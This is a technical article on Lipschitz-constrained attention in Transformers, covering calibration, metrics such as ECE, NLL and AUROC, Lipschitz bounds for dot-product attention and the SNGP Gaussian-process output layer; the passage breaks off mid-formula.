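# Lipschitz-constrained attention and overconfidence in Transformers

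## Attention, Lipschitz constants and overconfidence

Lipschitz-constrained attention is a family of designs for the attention layer, the part of a Transformer that lets each element of an input use information from all the others. Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models and many image classifiers. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The standard attention layer is not Lipschitz, and some researchers think this contributes to overconfidence, where a Transformer assigns too much probability to wrong answers. They have built attention layers that are Lipschitz, hoping to get probabilities that better match how often the model is right.

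Well-calibrated probabilities matter because people act on them. Gillis and Trappenberg observe in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) that people may not question a model that is 95% confident in a wrong class. If the model reports high uncertainty instead, a person has the chance to step in.

### Inside a Transformer

A Transformer works on a sequence of vectors, one for each token. In text a token is a word or a piece of one. In an image classifier it is a square patch of the picture, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into 16-pixel squares gives 196 tokens. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. One attention head multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value:

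$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V.$$

Queries and keys settle how much of token $j$ goes into the output for token $i$, and the values are what gets mixed. The head takes the inner product of query $q_i$ with every key $k_j$ and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. It then applies the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

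$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Suppose that in dot-product attention, one token's scaled scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the three values are the numbers 10, 0 and −10, the head outputs 5.75. The full layer, written out in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021), runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and uses one more matrix to mix their joined outputs.

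Attention is only part of a Transformer block. The block adds the attention output to the block's own input, a shortcut known as a residual connection. LayerNorm then subtracts the mean of each token's vector, divides by the standard deviation of its entries and applies a learned scale and shift. After that comes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), two linear layers with a smooth nonlinearity called GELU between them, which treats each token separately and has a residual connection and a LayerNorm of its own. In the arrangement that Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) use in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, this reads

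$$y = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + \mathrm{Attention}(x)), \qquad \mathrm{block}(x) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(y + \mathrm{MLP}(y)).$$

Many other Transformers put LayerNorm before the attention and the MLP instead. A classifier stacks several of these blocks and ends with a layer that produces one score, called a logit, per class. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Measuring sensitivity

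Formally, a function $f$ is Lipschitz if some number $L$ satisfies

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

and the smallest such $L$ is its Lipschitz constant. Distances here are ordinary Euclidean ones. For a differentiable function on the whole space, the constant equals the greatest stretch that the derivative applies at any point. The hyperbolic tangent passes the test, since its slope never exceeds 1. The exponential fails because its slope grows without limit, and $\sqrt{|x|}$ fails because its slope blows up at zero.

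Often only a bounded region is of interest. The function $x^2$ has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, but it has a constant of 2 between −1 and 1, and of 20 between −10 and 10. These are local Lipschitz constants, which mean little unless the region is given. Similarly, Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention has no global constant, though it has a finite one on any bounded set of inputs. The softmax by itself does have a global constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives it as ½, correcting the value of 1 found in earlier literature.

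A contraction is a map with a Lipschitz constant below 1, so it brings every pair of distinct points closer together. If $f$ is a contraction, then the residual connection $x + f(x)$ is invertible, so two different inputs always give different outputs.

An upper bound on sensitivity does not by itself preserve anything. The function that sends every input to zero has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and it erases all difference between a familiar input and a strange one. The bi-Lipschitz condition rules this out by bounding distances from below as well:

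$$L_1\|x_1 - x_2\| \le \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\| \le L_2\|x_1 - x_2\|, \qquad 0 < L_1 < 1 < L_2.$$

According to Ye and colleagues, the lower bound keeps a network's internal representation sensitive to changes that matter, and the upper bound keeps it from being too sensitive to changes that don't. They also require the distance to be semantically meaningful, which is demanding for images because shifting a picture by one pixel can alter thousands of pixel values without changing its content.

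Lipschitz bounds suit neural networks because they combine easily. If $g$ follows $h$, then

$$\mathrm{Lip}(g \circ h) \le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(h),$$

and adding two functions at most adds their constants, so a residual connection $x + f(x)$ has a constant of at most $1 + \mathrm{Lip}(f)$. For a linear layer the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, also known as the spectral norm, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by this number, or by an estimate of it, to cap the stretch.

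The product of per-layer bounds grows quickly with depth and can far exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant. Twelve layers with a bound of 2 each give a bound of 4,096 for the stack. The gap can appear with only two layers, for example if one triples the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next halves the first and triples the second. Each has a constant of 3, so the product rule gives a bound of 9, but together they multiply every distance by exactly 1.5. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for fully connected networks, as Kim and colleagues note, so work on deep networks usually relies on upper bounds.

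### Why training inflates confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. If it makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as this agreement at every level $p$:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the share of its predictions that prove correct. Ye and colleagues use the word for a single input, to mean a wrong prediction made with high probability. The two senses come apart: a perfectly calibrated model that gives 0.95 to each of 100 predictions will still get about five of them wrong.

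Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the true class. With three classes, doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) gives (4, 2, 0).

| Logits | Probabilities | Loss if the first class is true | Loss if the second class is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
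| (4, 2, 0) | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.14 | 2.14 |

The prediction is the first class in both rows. Doubling the logits cuts the loss by about two thirds if that prediction is right, and raises it by half if it is wrong. To see that this holds in general, write the loss for true class $y$ and logits $z$ as

$$-\log p_y = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}\Big).$$

When the network classifies an example correctly, every gap $z_y - z_j$ is positive, so multiplying all the logits by some $c > 1$ widens every gap and shrinks every term in the sum. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) states as a theorem that, for a classifier with perfect accuracy on its training set, scaling up the logits always lowers the loss, however large they already are. The network can do this by increasing the weights in its last layer, without learning anything new about the data.

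Networks do this, at least in small experiments. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained small networks, including a one-layer Transformer, on arithmetic modulo 113. They used no weight decay, the common practice of shrinking the weights slightly at every training step. Once a network got every training example right, its updates aligned strongly with a direction that scales the logits without changing the predictions. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, compared training with and without weight decay on similar toy problems. They measured the margin, the amount by which the true class's logit exceeds a smooth maximum of the others. The margin kept rising without weight decay, but with it levelled off near $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant in the widely used Adam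 optimiser. At the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, this limit is about 18.4, which is high enough to leave all the wrong classes a combined probability of roughly one in a hundred million.

Image classifiers show a milder version of this. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its test loss rose because its probabilities got worse. Less weight decay was also associated with worse calibration, though they don't claim that it was the cause.

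Cross-entropy is still a sound loss in principle. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities achieve the best score on average, so its minimum is perfectly calibrated given infinite data, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. If 70% of identical-looking images were cats and 30% were dogs, predicting "cat" with confidence above 0.7 would raise the loss on the dogs more than it lowered the loss on the cats. Training pushes logits ever larger when a flexible network can fit every example in a finite training set, because no errors remain to raise the loss as confidence grows.

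The mechanism also does not depend on attention, because the same algebra applies to any classifier with a softmax output, including the ResNet, which has no attention. If dot-product attention makes Transformers more overconfident, it must do so through a different mechanism, which needs separate evidence.

### Scoring a model's probabilities

Perfect calibration is a statement about infinitely many predictions, so researchers estimate it from groups. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the $n$ predictions:

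$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. Sixty fall in a high-confidence bin with an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 of those are right, so the accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.15. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60, and 22 are right, so the accuracy is 0.55 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it would still be 0.11 if 26 of the 40 had been right, which would make the model underconfident in that bin by 0.05.

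ECE also has more serious flaws. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which 60% of examples belong to one class. A model that predicts that class with 60% confidence on every input gets a perfect ECE. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives a variant that preserves accuracy. If a model is right 85% of the time, replacing its confidence on every input with 0.85 reduces its ECE to zero, but the confidence no longer distinguishes doubtful answers from reliable ones. ECE also varies with the choice of bins and, for a model of fixed quality, tends to shrink as the test set grows. Its standard form measures calibration only for the top predicted class.

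Two older scores penalize the uninformative model. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy loss averaged over test examples. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Some papers sum it over the classes, which gives a range of 0 to 2, and others divide that sum by the number of classes, which makes it at most 1, so readers have to check which version a paper uses. A model that answers with a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, as does the "60%" model. Its NLL is 0.33, compared with 0.67 for the "60%" model, and its Brier score in the divided form is 0.09, compared with 0.24.

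These scores have the opposite weakness, in that they mix accuracy with calibration. A model can lower its NLL by getting more examples right, even if its confidence matches its accuracy no better than before. Single examples can also have a large effect on NLL. A probability of 0.001 on the true class gives a loss of 6.9, and a probability of zero gives an infinite loss, so a few mislabelled test images can dominate the average. The Brier score limits how much any one mistake can add.

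A separate test measures whether a model is less confident on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a source unlike its training data. The tester mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs and ranks them by an uncertainty score, such as one minus the confidence. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

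AUROC depends only on how confidence scores are ranked, so a classifier can have a good AUROC even when its confidence is absurdly high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, yet the AUROC was 90% because its confidence on real digits was usually even higher.

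The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarizes a detector's precision and recall across all thresholds for flagging an input. When unfamiliar inputs are the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that are flagged. A random detector's AUPR is about the share of positives in the data, so a score means little without knowing which class was positive and how common it was. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a detector on photographs of scenes against the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, its AUPR was 97% with the unfamiliar images as positives and 89% with the familiar ones, compared with 67% and 33% for random guessing.

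A model that does well on one of these measures may not do well on another. Calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts how a model will behave once the data shift, so Gillis and Trappenberg recommend reporting several metrics.

The idea of reducing overconfidence by controlling attention's Lipschitz constant grew out of two earlier lines of work. In 2020 Jeremiah Liu and colleagues introduced SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process), which ties a network's uncertainty to an input's distance from the training data. In 2021 Kim and colleagues developed a Lipschitz form of attention, aimed at building invertible networks rather than improving calibration. Ye and colleagues combined the two in 2023 in a Transformer called LRFormer.

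## Why dot-product attention does not preserve distances

Dot-product attention violates both bounds of the bi-Lipschitz condition. It stretches some distances without limit, so a tiny change to one token can change the output greatly, and it shrinks others so much that clearly different inputs produce nearly the same output. The two failures need separate treatment because fixing the first can leave the second, and because Kim and colleagues proved only the first.

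### Stretching

The proof already works when each token is a single number. Call the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, set the value weight to 1, and let $a$ be the product of the query and key weights, which must not be zero. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is then $a x_i x_j$, and the output for token $i$ is

$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a x_i x_j)}{\sum_l \exp(a x_i x_l)}.$$

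Now nudge token $i$ and ask how fast its own output moves. If the scores $s_{ij}$ change by small amounts $ds_{ij}$, the softmax weights change by $P_{ij}\,(ds_{ij} - \sum_l P_{il}\,ds_{il})$. Putting in the scores gives

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = P_{ii} + a\,\mathrm{Var}_i + a\,P_{ii}\,x_i\,(x_i - f_i), \qquad \mathrm{Var}_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j^2 - f_i^2.$$

This is one entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The term $P_{ii}$ appears because token $i$ is one of the values in the average. $\mathrm{Var}_i$, the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, appears because moving the query changes the score of token $j$ at the rate $a x_j$, which shifts weight towards one end of the tokens' range. The last term comes from token $i$'s role as a key.

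When $x_i = 0$, every score in row $i$ is zero, so each token gets a weight of $1/n$ whatever its value. The last term vanishes, leaving $1/n$ plus $a$ times the ordinary variance of the tokens. Spreading the other tokens out can make this variance arbitrarily large. Dot-product attention therefore has no Lipschitz constant, since such a constant would have to bound every entry of the Jacobian.

Take three tokens $(0, s, -s)$ with $a = 1$. Their mean is zero and their variance is $2s^2/3$, so the entry for the first token is

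$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac{2s^2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}.$$

That is 67 at $s = 10$ and 6,667 at $s = 100$.

The output is an average of the tokens, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. But as $s$ grows, the output switches between these limits more abruptly. With $s = 100$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes its scores against the other two to 1 and −1, and its output jumps from 0 to 57.5. At 0.05 the output is 99.3, close to its upper limit. The slope grows with the square of $s$ because a larger $s$ both widens the output's range and narrows the input interval over which the output changes.

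Kim and colleagues extend the proof to tokens that are vectors, where a covariance matrix replaces the variance, and to layers with several heads. They also adjusted the input of a trained dot-product layer to increase the norm of its Jacobian, and the norm kept rising. Luo and colleagues give a looser reason for the failure, that the known upper bounds grow with the size of the input and the number of tokens. This does not prove the failure, because an upper bound can grow while the true constant stays fixed. The proof avoids this gap by giving inputs at which the derivative itself is arbitrarily large.

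Adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not solve the problem. A query bias only shifts the zero query to a different token value. If the query is $x_i + 5$, the scores in row $i$ all vanish at $x_i = -5$, and with tokens $(-5, 100, -100)$ the entry is 6,673. Kim and colleagues note that in higher dimensions, a token with a zero query exists whenever the query matrix has full rank. A key bias has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every score in a row, and the softmax is unchanged by a constant added to all its inputs.

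### Collapse

In the three-token example with $s = 100$, the derivative is 6,667 when the first token is at 0 but only about 0.00002 when it is at 0.2. At 0.2, almost all of the token's attention weight is on the token at 100, so its output is nearly 100 and small changes to its own value barely affect the output.

Attention can also bring two whole inputs much closer together. Compare the two-token inputs $(10, 12)$ and $(11, 12)$, again with $a = 1$ and without the residual connection. In the first, the token at 10 has scores of 100 with itself and 120 with its neighbour. Its weight on itself is therefore only about two in a billion, and its output is 12 to eight decimal places. In the second, the token at 11 has scores of 121 and 132, and its output is 11.99998. The token at 12 has nearly all its weight on itself in both cases. Both inputs therefore map to almost exactly $(12, 12)$, and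 the distance between them shrinks from 1 to about 0.00002.

Doubling every token, to $(20, 24)$ and $(22, 24)$, makes the output distance more than $10^{19}$ times smaller than the input distance. The ratio of output distance to input distance keeps falling towards zero as the tokens grow, so no positive lower bound $L_1$ satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition.

The residual connection restores the distance in this example. Adding the inputs back gives roughly $(22, 24)$ and $(23, 24)$, which are again 1 apart. But attention can also cancel the inputs that the residual connection adds back. If the value weight is −1 and all the tokens are equal, attention returns minus their common value, so the block maps both $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$ to exactly $(0, 0)$. This could not happen if attention were a contraction, which dot-product attention in general is not.

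Kim and colleagues tested numerically whether the residual connection preserves information. They took attention layers with eight heads and random weights, fed them 64 tokens of 64 dimensions with one token set to zero, and tried to recover the input from the output of $x + c\,f(x)$, for $c$ between 0.5 and 0.9. Their method starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces it with the output minus $c\,f(\text{guess})$. It failed for dot-product attention with both random and trained weights. They concede that this does not disprove invertibility. The method can fail even on invertible maps. For example, if $f(x) = 2x$, then $x + f(x) = 3x$ is invertible, but the error in the guess doubles at every step.

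The 2021 theorem concerns only stretching. It shows that dot-product attention is not bi-Lipschitz, since that condition requires both an upper and a lower bound. It does not support the claim that attention merges inputs that should stay apart. That claim needs a further argument, such as the two-token example.

### What LayerNorm changes

Both failures so far rely on arbitrarily large tokens, but LayerNorm limits the size of tokens in a working Transformer. Vectors pass through it just before they reach attention, whether it is placed before the attention layer or after the previous block. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that this puts every token on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on LayerNorm's learned scale and shift. With a scale of 1 and no shift, each token has length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is its number of entries. For the 768 entries used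 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that length is 27.7. In two trained versions of BERT, a Google language model that also uses 768 entries per token, typical lengths at the layers Castin et al. studied were about 15.5 and 21.5.

Dot-product attention therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant on the inputs it actually receives, and the infinite stretching in the theorem cannot occur there.

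A finite constant can still be very large, as Kim and colleagues stress. LayerNorm does not remove the configuration that causes the stretching. Without a shift, a normalised token can't be the zero vector, but its query can still be zero. A GPT-2 head maps 768 numbers to a query of 64, so at least 704 independent directions give a query of zero. A token pointing in one of these directions attends uniformly to the others, and their covariance determines how fast its output can change. LayerNorm limits that covariance to roughly the square of the token length. Since the scale is learned, training can raise this limit, and doubling the scale quadruples it.

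LayerNorm can also magnify distances measured before the normalisation. It divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges differences between vectors whose entries are nearly equal. Implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Kim and colleagues show that LayerNorm is then Lipschitz, but their bound, which they call loose, is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The vector $(t, -t)$ shows that the Lipschitz constant does grow at this rate as $\epsilon$ shrinks. LayerNorm sends its first entry to $t/\sqrt{t^2 + \epsilon}$, which has a slope of $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ at $t = 0$, or about 316 if $\epsilon$ is $10^{-5}$.

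Attention can still collapse distances when its inputs are bounded. When all the tokens are equal, attention is uniform, and each output is the mean of the values. Small movements of the tokens that cancel on average then leave the outputs unchanged to first order. In one dimension with $a = 1$, the input $(1, 1)$ maps to itself and $(1.01, 0.99)$ maps to about $(1.0001, 1.0001)$, so attention shrinks the distance between the two inputs a hundredfold. If the movements are a tenth as large, the distance shrinks a thousandfold. The ratio of output distance to input distance therefore has no positive lower bound on a region that includes such inputs, however small the region is. This example rules out a guarantee but does not show that the damage is common, since real inputs seldom contain identical tokens, partly because Transformers usually add information about each token's position.

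### How large the constant can be

On a bounded region, the Lipschitz constant of dot-product attention depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the value matrix is the identity and every token in an image of 196 patches gives all its attention to the same patch. If that patch moves by a distance of 1, all 196 outputs also move by 1, so the Euclidean distance between the old and new output of the whole layer is $\sqrt{196} = 14$. A single token that receives all the attention is therefore enough to make the constant grow as the square root of the sequence length.

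Castin and colleagues proved that it grows no faster. Write $A = W_Q W_K^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$ for the matrix that produces the scores, and let $R$ be the greatest length a token can have. For a single head $f$ acting on $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|\,\Big(\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n\Big)^{1/2},$$

where the norms of matrices are spectral norms. An earlier bound from Hu and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues set beside this one, has a factor of $n(n+1)$. For 196 tokens that factor is 38,612, compared with 14 for the square root. The square-root rate also holds for masked attention, the kind in text generators, where each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. For a layer with several heads, one adds up the heads' bounds after multiplying each by the norm of its output matrix.

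The square root is the true rate in the worst case, and no better proof could lower it at realistic lengths. Castin and colleagues constructed inputs with one token far from all the rest, which sit together at a single point, and showed that the local constant there is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$ as long as

$$n \le 1 + e^{2R^2\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a number computed from the eigenvalues of $A$. In trained BERT and GPT-2 models they found $R^2\gamma$ to be between about 100 and 1,000. Even the lower figure allows sequences of more than $10^{86}$ tokens.

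For extremely long sequences the square-root bound becomes useless, because it tends to infinity with $n$. Castin and colleagues therefore also state a bound that does not depend on length, which follows from earlier calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues. It treats the input as a probability distribution over token positions instead of a list, an approach physicists call mean-field. Distance between two inputs becomes the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The result is

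$$\mathrm{Lip} \le \|W_V\|\,\big(1 + 3\|A\|R^2\big)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

The bound that does not depend on $n$ grows exponentially with the square of the token norm $R$. Castin and colleagues found inputs where the Lipschitz constant does grow exponentially in $R^2$, though with a smaller exponent, so the exponential is not just a flaw in the proof. These inputs contain exponentially many tokens.

None of these formulas uses the attention weights that a particular input produces. A bound by Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, does. For an input $X$ with attention weights $P$, the norm of the head's Jacobian is at most

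$$\|W_V\|\,\Big(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|M(P_i)\|\Big), \qquad M(p) = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top.$$

$M(P_i)$ is the Jacobian of the softmax for token $i$, and its norm measures how easily that token's attention shifts. The norm reaches its maximum of ½ when a token splits its attention equally between two others. It is 1/196 when attention is uniform over 196 tokens, and it approaches zero as attention concentrates on one token. In the example $(0, 100, -100)$, the zero token attends uniformly to three tokens, so the norm is 1/3 and the whole bound is about 13,334. The true norm of the attention Jacobian is about 6,667, so the bound is too high by a factor of two.

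Yudin and colleagues also rework the square-root bound into the simpler $\|W_V\|\sqrt{n}\,(1 + 2\|A\|R^2)$. This improves on the theorem stated by Castin and colleagues, but the proof in their appendix has $n+1$ where the theorem has $4n+1$, which usually gives an even lower bound. The table compares these bounds for 196 tokens and a value matrix of norm 1.

| $\lVert A\rVert R^2$ | Castin and colleagues, as stated | Castin and colleagues, from the proof | Yudin and colleagues, square-root form | Mean-field bound |
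|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 34 | 42 | 30 |
| 10 | 486 | 244 | 294 | $1.5 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 100 | 4,853 | 2,431 | 2,814 | $2 \times 10^{89}$ |

The mean-field bound is the lowest only in the first row. Trained models are at the bottom of the table or below it, because $\|A\|$ is at least $\gamma$, and $R^2\gamma$ was at least about 100 in the models that Castin and colleagues examined. LayerNorm thus makes the infinite Lipschitz constant finite, but these bounds still allow values in the thousands for a single head.

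### Measurements on trained models

Real inputs may be far from the worst case. Castin and colleagues checked this on BERT, a masked version of BERT, and GPT-2. They cut passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles into sequences of 2 to 100 tokens and recorded the resulting inputs to a given attention layer. Then they computed the local Lipschitz constant at each input, which is the largest singular value of the Jacobian there. For 100 tokens the Jacobian is 76,800 by 76,800, so they used power iteration, which finds the largest singular value by repeated multiplication without forming the matrix.

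On real text, the Lipschitz constant of both BERT models grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$. At that rate, making a passage 16 times as long doubles the layer's sensitivity, compared with quadrupling it in the worst case. A GPT-2 with random weights showed the same growth. On the researchers' constructed inputs, the growth rate rose to $\sqrt{n}$, as the theory predicts. For the BERT models, the token vectors in these inputs were about as long as real ones. The random GPT-2 reached $\sqrt{n}$ growth only with token vectors of length 100, far above the 27.7 that its LayerNorm produces.

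The trained GPT-2 was an exception, as its constant could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$ on ordinary text. Castin and colleagues trace this to GPT-2's learned position vectors, which make the average length of its token vectors depend on how long the sequence is. The theorem still holds, but it assumes a fixed $R$, and in GPT-2 $R$ changes with $n$. Because training does not fix $R$, $\sqrt{n}$ is not necessarily a limit on how fast a trained model's constant grows.

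Yudin and colleagues compared the bounds with exact values in every head and layer of ViT-L, a large Transformer image classifier, on 5,000 ImageNet images. Their bound was much closer to the exact values than earlier bounds, even though it can grow linearly with sequence length and so looks worse in theory. Much of the improvement comes from a more accurate estimate of the softmax term, with an average error of 3.5%, compared with 85% for the next best estimate.

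Because the bound depends on the attention weights, it also suggests a way to reduce sensitivity during training. Yudin and colleagues added JaSMin, a penalty on the softmax term, while fine-tuning a smaller image Transformer on CIFAR-100. The trained network's local Lipschitz constant fell considerably. Its accuracy on images that an attacker altered by up to 4/255 per pixel rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%.

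The penalty pushes each token's attention either towards uniform or towards a single token, because the softmax term is small only at those extremes. Attention can lose information at both. A token that attends uniformly receives only an average of the values, and a token that attends to one other receives only a copy of that token's value. Reducing the stretch of a dot-product layer in this way can therefore bring it closer to collapse, and measuring the largest singular value would not reveal this. Detecting collapse requires the smallest singular value, which neither Castin and colleagues nor Yudin and colleagues set out to measure.

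## From bounded sensitivity to lower confidence

Ye and colleagues argue that Lipschitz continuity can keep a classifier from making overconfident predictions on OOD inputs, but they derive no bound on confidence to support this. Their reasoning comes mainly from SNGP, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* and Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) developed further in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. Both groups argue that a classifier should grow less certain as inputs move away from its training data. This requires hidden layers that keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones and an output layer that converts distance into uncertainty. An upper bound on sensitivity is only a small part of this argument and does not itself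 lower confidence.

### Why uncertainty should grow with distance

Suppose a classifier is trained on one region of the input space but may receive inputs from anywhere. The training data contain no information about the true labels outside that region, so Liu and colleagues look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss, as if an opponent chose those labels.

For the Brier score the answer is easy to derive. If the model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and the true class is $k$, the score summed over classes is $1 - 2p_k + \sum_j p_j^2$. The opponent picks the class with the lowest probability, so the worst case is

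$$1 - 2\min_k p_k + \sum_j p_j^2.$$

The uniform prediction has the largest possible minimum probability and the smallest possible sum of squared probabilities, so no other prediction has a lower worst-case score. With ten classes, that score is 0.9. A model that puts 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others can score as high as 1.81.

Liu and colleagues prove the same for a broad family of scores that includes NLL. If $q(x)$ is the probability that $x$ comes from the training region, the best prediction overall is

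$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is what the model has learned from its data. With ten classes, a learned probability of 0.98 becomes 0.54 when $q(x)$ is one half.

The assumption of an opponent is pessimistic, as they acknowledge. A model trained on trucks but not pickup trucks does better on a pickup if it predicts "truck" with some confidence than if it spreads its probability evenly over cats, ships and frogs.

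The theorem leaves open how to estimate $q(x)$, and Liu and colleagues turn to distance from the training data for this. They call distance awareness a necessary condition for good uncertainty, but their argument connecting the two is informal. Their definition requires uncertainty to be a monotonic function of an input's average distance from the training data. Taken literally, this gives odd results when half the training data sit at −10 and half at 10, because the empty midpoint and the training points all have an average distance of 10. The 2020 version averages squared distances, which gives 100 for the midpoint and 200 for the training points, so the model would have to be at least as certain at the midpoint as on its own training data. The argument needs distance from the nearest training examples, and the output layer that Liu and colleagues propose does respond to that distance.

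An ordinary output layer computes each logit as the inner product of the hidden representation $h(x)$ with a weight vector, so confidence depends on how far $h(x)$ is from the boundary between classes. In Liu and colleagues' tests on two-dimensional toy data, even an ensemble of ten ordinary networks was uncertain only near that boundary. Its predictions were confident for a distant cluster that was absent from the training data.

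SNGP replaces the output layer with one that measures distance in the hidden space, and it imposes a bi-Lipschitz condition on the hidden layers so that distances in that space reflect distances between inputs. The condition's lower bound is meant to prevent feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same hidden representation as familiar ones, so no output layer can distinguish them.

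### The Gaussian process output layer

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in this case functions from a hidden vector to a logit. Before training, the logits of any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The covariance between two of them is

$$k(h, h') = \sigma^2 \exp\!\big(-\|h - h'\|^2/2\big),$$

so neighbours have similar logits and distant inputs have nearly independent ones. Seeing a training example reduces the variance around it. With $\sigma = 1$ and a single noise-free observation, the variance at hidden distance $r$ is $1 - e^{-r^2}$, which is 0 at the observed point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

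The exact calculation inverts a matrix with one row per training example, which is too slow for large datasets. SNGP approximates it with random Fourier features. It passes the hidden vector through a fixed random layer,

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{2\sigma^2/D}\;\cos(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ has standard Gaussian entries and each entry of $b$ is a random angle. Averaging $2\cos(u+b)\cos(v+b)$ over the random angle gives $\cos(u-v)$. Averaging $\cos(w \cdot (h - h'))$ over a Gaussian $w$ gives $\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/2)$. The inner product of two feature vectors therefore approximates the covariance, with a typical error of about $\sigma^2/\sqrt{D}$. The image experiments use $D = 1024$, which makes the error about 3% of $\sigma^2$.

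The logit for class $k$ is $\phi(h) \cdot \beta_k$. The network learns the weights $\beta_k$ together with its hidden layers, by ordinary gradient descent. To find out how uncertain those weights are, SNGP fits a Gaussian around their trained values, a technique known as the Laplace approximation. With two classes, the inverse of that Gaussian's covariance matrix, called the precision matrix, is

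$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

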